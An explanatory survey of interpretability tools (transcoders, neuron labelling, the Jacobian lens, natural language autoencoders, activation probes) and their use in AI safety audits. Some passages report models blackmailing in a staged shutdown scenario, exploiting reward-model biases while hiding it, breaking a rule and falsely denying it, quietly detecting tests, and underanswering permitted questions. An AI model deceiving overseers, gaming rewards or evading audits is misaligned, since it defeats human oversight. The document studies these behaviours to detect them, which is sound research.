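A shared dictionary works only for the model and layer its developers trained it on. Further training can change the model's activations, so a company that adapts Llama to its own documents has to check whether the old features still fit. Researchers who follow a model through training have the same problem with every saved version.

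### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder describes both for an MLP layer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) explains that a transcoder takes the layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output through a sparse set of internal features.

This lets researchers measure connections between features with much less compute, because they don't have to run the model again to test each one. Each feature has a direction it reads from the residual stream and one it writes to. Suppose a feature in an early layer has an activation of 3, and the dot product of its write direction with the read direction of a later feature is 0.4. The first feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the second.

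An attribution graph is a map of these contributions for one prompt. Software builds it roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and find which transcoder features are active on each token.
2. Hold the attention weights and normalisation steps at their values from that run, much as relevance patching (RelP) does. The remaining connections between features are then simple multiplications and additions.
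3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer.
4. Add the transcoders' errors as separate parts of the graph, and remove features that contribute little to the answer.

The result describes a replacement model that uses transcoders in place of the MLP layers, so researchers still need to test the main claims by changing features in the original model.

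Ordinary transcoders also leave attention unexplained. To try to replace all of GPT-2, nuppal trained one type of transcoder for the MLP layers and two more for attention. The query and key features were sparse, with about 10 to 20 active per token.

Anthropic's attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to their own MLP layer and every later one. This shortens the graph because the same concept doesn't have to appear as a new feature in every layer. But each feature needs a separate write direction for each layer it can affect. With 65,536 features in each of 32 layers, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 150 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the set of ordinary autoencoders.

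### Averaging over a whole turn

Once the dictionary is finished, somebody still has to read the results. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token chatbot reply produces 25,000 feature activations. Many concern punctuation, grammar or the exact wording, which rarely matter in a safety investigation.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tested a simple remedy in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. They averaged the residual stream over every token in a turn (a single message from the user or the assistant) and trained a sparse autoencoder on those averages. With this method, the same 500-token reply has about 50 active features to read.

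They compared this turn-averaged autoencoder with an ordinary one, training both on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a large collection of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were for digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged one's strongest feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

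Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared both sets of features in two tests. In the discrimination test, it had to pick out the right turn from ten random turns using only the features. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often refer to particular words in the text. In the coverage test, it chose the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of the turn 77% of the time.

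Turn-averaged features are a better starting point for finding conversations in which the assistant gave wrong answers. Ordinary features are more useful for finding the exact words that triggered a behaviour. Averaging can hide something that happens on only a few tokens, such as a brief sign that the model recognises a test. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and both judgements came from the same language model.

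### Labelling by language models

The 32 autoencoders in the earlier example have about 2.1 million features, far too many for people to label, but language models can label them. In a method that EleutherAI published in July 2024, a language model receives passages that activate a feature, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the passages share. One set of passages contains "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a suitable label would be "idioms".

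Another run of the language model checks the label. In a detection test, the model uses the label to predict which passages in a mixed set activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it uses the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older test, the model predicts an activation for every token, which takes far more computation.

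EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The table breaks down the cost per million features. Each checking cost covers five examples per feature.

| Step | Input tokens per feature | Cost with GPT-4o mini | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
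| Checking by detection or fuzzing | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Checking by simulation | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

These prices are more than two years old, and developers have since replaced the models, so the token counts are a better guide to the method's current cost. Writing a million labels takes about 963 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. This would cost about $1,100 at an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Checking each label on more examples would quickly cost more than writing it.

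Low-cost tests can miss errors in low-cost labels. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it will pass a test against random text because most random passages don't contain "stop". When EleutherAI had a language model write new sentences from the labels, the sentences for a significant fraction of labels failed to activate the corresponding features.

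Some features can also be understood only by their effects. One that EleutherAI examined activated on various function words and punctuation marks, which suggested no clear label, but it made the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next.

The same methods work on neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the descriptions were as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 459,000 MLP neurons, less than a quarter of the number of features in the 32 autoencoders, and labelling them doesn't require training a dictionary first.

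A more recent project, the *Neuron Persona Library*, labels neurons by what happens when they are artificially strengthened or weakened. It pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?", and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies. Qwen gave an identity other than an AI in about 4% of the 884,736 final replies, and called itself a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up. The project shows that it is now possible to test and label every neuron in a mid-sized model, but nobody has checked the labels by hand, and a neuron may behave differently with another prompt.

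### Circuits made of neurons

Labels are useful for tracing an answer only if a fairly small number of neurons explains it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject–verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They compared the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with features from Llama Scope.

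They chose the highest-scoring neurons or features as a circuit and set everything else to its average activation. They tested each circuit for both faithfulness and completeness. If a circuit is complete, setting the circuit itself to its average activation should remove the model's preference for the right verb. They chose circuits using 300 sentence pairs of each type and tested them on 40 more.

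Two changes produced much smaller neuron circuits than in earlier studies. Measuring the activations of individual neurons, instead of the layer's output, which mixes them together, made circuits about 100 times smaller. With Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. Switching to RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of Integrated Gradients used, and was the best attribution method in a test on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

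The result held on two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope features. But subject–verb agreement is a simple task, and the score depends only on the difference between two verbs, so Arora and colleagues also asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, which takes two steps. They found small groups of neurons that map the city to its state, and changing those groups changed the answer.

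They argue that neurons are also more faithful, because they are part of the original model and leave no reconstruction error. A dictionary can have other faults that neurons avoid. It may split one concept among several features, or a broad feature may fail to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a narrower one activates instead.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, who is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neuron directions have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A direction is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, since the two sides can mean different things.

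On this account, neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts usually started with one concept and then added related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think the combination was random.

Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from image models. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early and closely studied model, had almost no readable neurons. After Cammarata improved the model's design and retrained it at the same size on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This held across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If superposition were what made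 neurons hard to read, each neuron in a smaller network should instead have combined more unrelated concepts.

The 90% figure for language models is less certain because it depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic may also respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of one job, but someone else might count them as three separate jobs. Cammarata also cautions against treating the figure as a precise measure.

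The companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has more formal tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons. The team asked three questions:

- **How many neurons matter at once?** They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero on each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.
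- **How many jobs does each neuron have?** They traced which earlier parts activate a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Can a short description predict a neuron's behaviour?** AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

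The 95% result is the weakest, because random text is an easy comparison, as EleutherAI's "stop" example shows. The 73% result is better evidence, because the predictions have to perform part of the neuron's function inside the model. Both tests favour strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues say have most of the effect on the model. They also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

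### Neurons against trained tools

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic's Fellows research programme, published two studies of neurons in November 2026. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama activates on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word.

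Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, so this figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the researchers could still follow how the model recalled a fact.

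The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Sparse autoencoders, probes (small classifiers that read activations) and steering vectors all need training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap instead had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose existing neurons, using each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most and the words it promoted.

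Researchers have detected harmful text by reading the activations of chosen neurons. This generally worked better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a company that has thousands of labelled harmful messages. Neurons are more useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

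Neurons did better at steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and neurons helped show how they hid it.

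### Objections

The most direct reply to Goodfire so far concerns the number of neurons needed. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure in Goodfire's paper. They tested 23 open models. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

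| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

They also found that Goodfire's test had left out one group of neurons that runs on every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons needed from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of layer by layer, reduces that share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens into groups. They have not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

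These results are compatible with the 200-neuron circuits, because Arora and colleagues needed only the neurons that separate one verb form from another, while inneratom-ai preserved the model's predictions on ordinary text. Someone with a narrow question may have a few hundred neurons to read, but a complete account of a single prediction by the largest Gemma model would involve hundreds of thousands. A dictionary should give a shorter list, because training pushes most of its features to zero. To find out how much shorter, researchers would need to compare neurons and dictionary features at the same rise in loss.

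inneratom-ai did not test whether each neuron has one main job, which they plan to do next, and their post does not defend trained dictionaries. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, put the case for dictionaries in August, before Goodfire's essay. They say that a neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context, and that dictionary methods separate these contributions. But they also point out a limit that applies even to a perfect dictionary. All its features share the narrow residual stream, so two features that never occur together can appear to have a strong connection. Attribution graphs partly avoid this because they include only features active on the same prompt.

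*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides may be partly right. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry information from every layer, but not in MLP neurons, where it would create too much interference. If so, researchers could use neurons instead of dictionaries to study MLP layers, but would still need another tool for the residual stream. This is a prediction about large models that draws on work with toy models.

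A more basic objection, which applies to both neurons and dictionaries, is that a label correct at one strength may be wrong at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors that each worked for one task produced an unrelated behaviour when added together. Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, so naturally occurring features may be more predictable. Researchers who steer a model should still test the strength they plan to use.

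### Building readable concepts into the model

Guide Labs, an AI company, instead builds readable concepts into a model during training. In the general form of this design, called a concept bottleneck, the model has to convert its internal state into a list of labelled concepts before it produces an output. If "legal language" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for a possible next word, it adds 3 points to that word's score. The normal calculation therefore also provides the explanation, as it does in an explainable boosting machine.

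This avoids training a dictionary and guessing at labels afterwards, but developers need to choose concepts and label training text beforehand. They also can't add the design to a finished model without further training. A fixed list will miss some concepts that the model needs, and if developers add an unlabelled channel to carry those, some of each output will remain unexplained. The approach is most attractive to developers who are about to train a new model and can compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary one.

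### Who uses these methods

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence of use beyond research. Its staff typically find conversations in which a model behaves worryingly, then look for important sparse autoencoder features in them. They can use those features to monitor other conversations or to build attribution graphs. They also used groups of features in the safety assessment published with Claude Opus 4.6, which counts as production use, although the company still describes the features as unwieldy to work with. Its interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to decompose whole models (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

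In a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user stated a harmful purpose. Researchers traced the drop to an internal feature for refusal that kept attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer.

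The evidence for using single neurons comes from research at Goodfire, Transluce, Stanford and Anthropic's Fellows programme. Goodfire has published a browsable atlas of neurons, Transluce has released its neuron descriptions and circuit-tracing code, and Neuronpedia has a public circuit-tracing tool. Neurons are now the easier starting point for a team that has an open model but no budget to train a dictionary.

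## The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders: turning internal states into words

Neurons and dictionary features need labels before people can interpret them. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation directly into words without this step. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words with a small amount of arithmetic. A natural language autoencoder uses two language models to write several short paragraphs about the activation. The autoencoder takes thousands of times as much computation as the lens but leaves less for a person to interpret.

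### How the Jacobian lens works

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the final state of the residual stream by a table called the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to earlier layers. It works well near the end of the model, but earlier layers represent concepts in different directions, so the top-scoring tokens there are often meaningless fragments.

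Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by first converting the earlier activation into the form that the final layer uses. They do so with a Jacobian, which is a table of slopes. Each entry measures how fast one number in an output changes when one number in the input changes. For layer ℓ, the lens uses

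J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at that layer on token t, h_final,t′ is the final activation on token t′, and t′ is either the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and in the final layer the first raises the score for "spider" and the second for "eight". Adding 1 to the second number at an earlier layer raises the final layer's first number by 3 in one passage and by 1 in another, and doesn't change the final layer's second number. The average increase is 2, so the Jacobian lens converts an earlier activation of (0, 2) to (4, 0) and decodes it as "spider". The logit lens would leave the activation at (0, 2) and decode it as "eight".

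In any single passage, the slopes depend on how the model is using a concept at that point. Averaging over many passages keeps the effects common to most of them, so the top words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per passage for each number in the final activation. If activations are 4,096 numbers wide, fitting on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens takes about as much computation as running the model on a billion tokens. The same passes produce the maps for every layer. In a 32-layer model, the maps together have about 537 million entries, as many as one of the 32 sparse autoencoders in the earlier example. The lens beat older methods with only ten passages, and using ten instead of 1,000 would cut the computation by 99%.

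### Testing the lens

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens picks out "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's "spider" component for an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

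They also compared the Jacobian lens with two alternatives, the logit lens and the tuned lens, on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an unstated intermediate step that the researchers knew in advance. The Jacobian lens was best at finding that step on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and large for arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate step.

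Outside researchers have reproduced some of these results. *The Jacobian lens*, from mlx.void.app, reran the six tests and also found that the method beat the logit lens on all of them. On misspelled words, it scored 0.781 against the logit lens's 0.432, where 1 means that the lens always ranks the right word first. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic had invited.

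The lens can also find assessments that a model doesn't express. In one staged safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens picked out "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's suspicion was therefore part of the reason it had behaved well.

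### What the lens misses

The lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a version that covers about 12,700 whole words, but adding each word takes a few hundred model runs. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. It is easy to see how "spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together, but "reward" and "bias" together could mean several things.

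A more serious limitation is that much of a model's computation never passes through the directions the lens reads. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" component for "French". The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, describes these as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

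In a similar experiment, the model tracked line lengths well enough to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked for the count. A well-practised harmful behaviour might likewise not show up in the lens, so safety researchers can't treat its absence there as evidence that a model is harmless.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Two later versions improve the averaging. One, the R-lens, calculates the slopes with the backward-pass rules from relevance patching (RelP), which hold certain nonlinear steps fixed but don't change the model's forward pass. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, this gives cleaner readings in early layers.

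Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey presented the J++ lens in the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, although some have very noisy slopes that distort the average. The J++ lens is built as follows:

1. Group the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones.
2. Fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster, using the R-lens rules.
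3. Combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings.
4. Filter out words that keep appearing for no good reason.

The result is still one map per layer, so a reading takes no more computation than before, and existing software can use the new maps without being modified. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the new maps reveal the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They describe the work as preliminary.

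### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a short list of features and then rebuilds it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR the reconstructor, training reduces the average of

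‖h − AR(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and rebuilding every activation perfectly scores 1. Training has two stages:

1. **Learn to summarise.** Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, focusing on what a model would need to know to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of its snippet, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This usually brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.
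2. **Learn from the reconstruction error.** The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns directly from its mistakes. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

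The first stage is needed to keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers started writing garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode, so the score rose while the descriptions became useless.

### Comparing the costs

The figures for reading one activation assume a model with 8 billion parameters, activations 4,096 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

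| | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Backward passes on up to 1,000 short passages | Two language models to train; the second stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs for Gemma 3 27B |
| Reading one activation | About 1.1 billion operations | About 8 trillion operations, to write 500 tokens |
| Result | Ranked list of single tokens | Several short paragraphs |
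| Work left for a person | Working out how the words relate | Checking for false details |

Nearly all of the lens's arithmetic goes into scoring the full vocabulary. A company that monitors only a few warning words can skip most of that arithmetic, because scoring each word takes only one dot product per activation.

The autoencoder instead saves researchers the work of looking through example passages to work out what a feature means, and they don't have to choose in advance what to look for. But describing every token of a 500-token reply produces 250,000 tokens of text, so researchers have to sample tokens or get another language model to search the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or for monitoring a model throughout training.

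### Results on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested the autoencoders' descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three models, although some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. It also did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest reconstruction score, so when comparing different models, a higher reconstruction score doesn't necessarily mean more useful descriptions. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests don't show that the autoencoders find anything that couldn't be learned from the text.

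Stronger evidence comes from editing the descriptions. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet in which "grab it" should rhyme with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description therefore captured something the model was using to plan the line, though the edited plan was not always coherent.

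The method also helped when researchers had no specific hypothesis. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the answer began, and before anything in the message hinted at Russian. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

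Another use is to detect when a model suspects a test without saying so. The team generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Noqta (2026) reports secondhand that the rate was 26% on a coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

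The researchers expected these rates to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the rates fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried. However, a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the number of responses the method flagged was lower than the number that openly mentioned a test, because a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage containing the mention.

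### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The hardest test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover both the odd behaviour and the reason for it.

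Agents with the natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably observed this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias in the autoencoder's output. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them.

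Most attempts still failed. Noqta reports success rates of 12% to 15% with the autoencoder and under 3% for the baselines. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage. A developer with access to the training data should therefore search that data before paying for an autoencoder.

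The Jacobian lens also showed signs of this objective in a model from the same experiment. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication question, but never in a normal version of the model. This result is impressive for such a simple calculation, but Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to look for.

An auditing agent compared the two methods by using each to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts. On the Russian answer, it scored 6.0 out of 10 against the autoencoder's 9.9, because it showed no sign of Russian before the user mentioned vodka. On a case about exploiting a reward, it scored 4.5 against 10.0, because its word lists were too vague to settle the question. The test favoured the autoencoder, whose earlier findings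 supplied the correct answers. It also limited the lens to one layer.

The two methods could work well together, with the lens used to decide where to run the autoencoder. In another experiment on Opus 4.6, the autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as signs that the model suspected it was being tested. A simple score based on how strongly the lens picked out "fictional" and "simulation" ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. But because the autoencoder flagged only 0.2% of positions, most alarms from the lens alone would probably be false.

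### False details in the descriptions

A description can help rebuild an activation and still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. The reconstructor only has to produce numbers close to the original ones, and the name of a related source can help by indicating that the topic is Korean history, even though the detail is wrong. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training.

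Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim.

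They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which suggests most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The checks on false claims cover only statements about the text, which anyone can read. Nobody can check claims about the model's suspicions or intentions this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could also produce plausible guesses that go beyond what the activation contains. A lens reading comes from a fixed calculation, so it is much less prone to this problem.

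Important findings need support from another method. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the calculator returned anything.

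*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, also recommends independent checks before treating repeated themes as audit findings. It adds that if developers rewarded a model for having harmless-looking descriptions, the model might learn to get such descriptions from the autoencoder without becoming any safer, and the descriptions would lose their value for audits.

### Activation oracles

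An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language a text is in. It suits researchers who already know what they want to ask. But developers can train one only on examples with known answers, and the question may suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess yes, so an autoencoder that mentions Russian unprompted provides better evidence.

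Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their Opus 4.6 verbaliser into an oracle by training it further on questions and answers. It did better than an oracle with no earlier training in reading activations. However, a simpler form of earlier training, in which the model learns to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well and took less computation. Small changes in a question's wording shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%, and the oracles also confidently made up details.

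### Who uses these methods

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in production, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to and added a line claiming that it hadn't. Anthropic reports that the autoencoder showed the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. In future audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so.

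The evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from research, including studies of transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit. Anthropic has released code for both methods and trained autoencoders for several open models. The J++ lens has its own code and fitted maps. Neuronpedia hosts interactive versions of both methods, so people can try them on open models without fitting a lens or training an autoencoder.

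## Activation probes: checking a model's internal state while it runs

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses activations a model has already computed to detect one chosen property, such as whether a user is trying to plan a cyberattack. Probes need less computation than any other way of reading a model's internal state, which suits companies that serve millions of people and want to check every conversation. Writing a description of each activation, as a natural language autoencoder does, would take far more computation than answering the user. Both Google and OpenAI now run probes routinely.

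### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a fixed offset, the probe raises an alarm when

σ(w · x + b) > τ,

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. To score a whole message, the software can average w · x over all the tokens before adding b. Developers train the probe on labelled examples, adjusting w and b until examples with the property score high and the rest score low. The language model itself stays unchanged.

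If activations are 8,192 numbers wide, a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications per token. A model with 70 billion parameters does about 70 billion multiplications to process the same token, so the probe adds roughly one multiplication for every 8.5 million the model does. Its weights fit in 33 kilobytes. Running 100 probes, each for a different property, would add about one multiplication for every 85,000.

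The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation, which means processing all the text again. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. Goodfire employees similarly told Latent Space, a technology podcast, that a company with probes doesn't have to host a second large model.

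Much of the expense of a probe is upfront, in collecting and labeling training examples. A probe also fits only one layer of one model, so a new model generally needs a new probe.

Probes provide a very limited explanation. A probe can show that the model's activations resemble those it has when processing requests for help with a cyberattack, and the scores for individual tokens show where in the text the resemblance is strongest. But it doesn't show what caused the signal, where the model learned the concept or what the model will do with it. It also detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so a probe for cyberattacks would not have uncovered the Russian-language problem in Opus 4.6. When no labelled examples are available, developers can use the model's existing neurons as detectors, though these are usually less accurate than trained classifiers.

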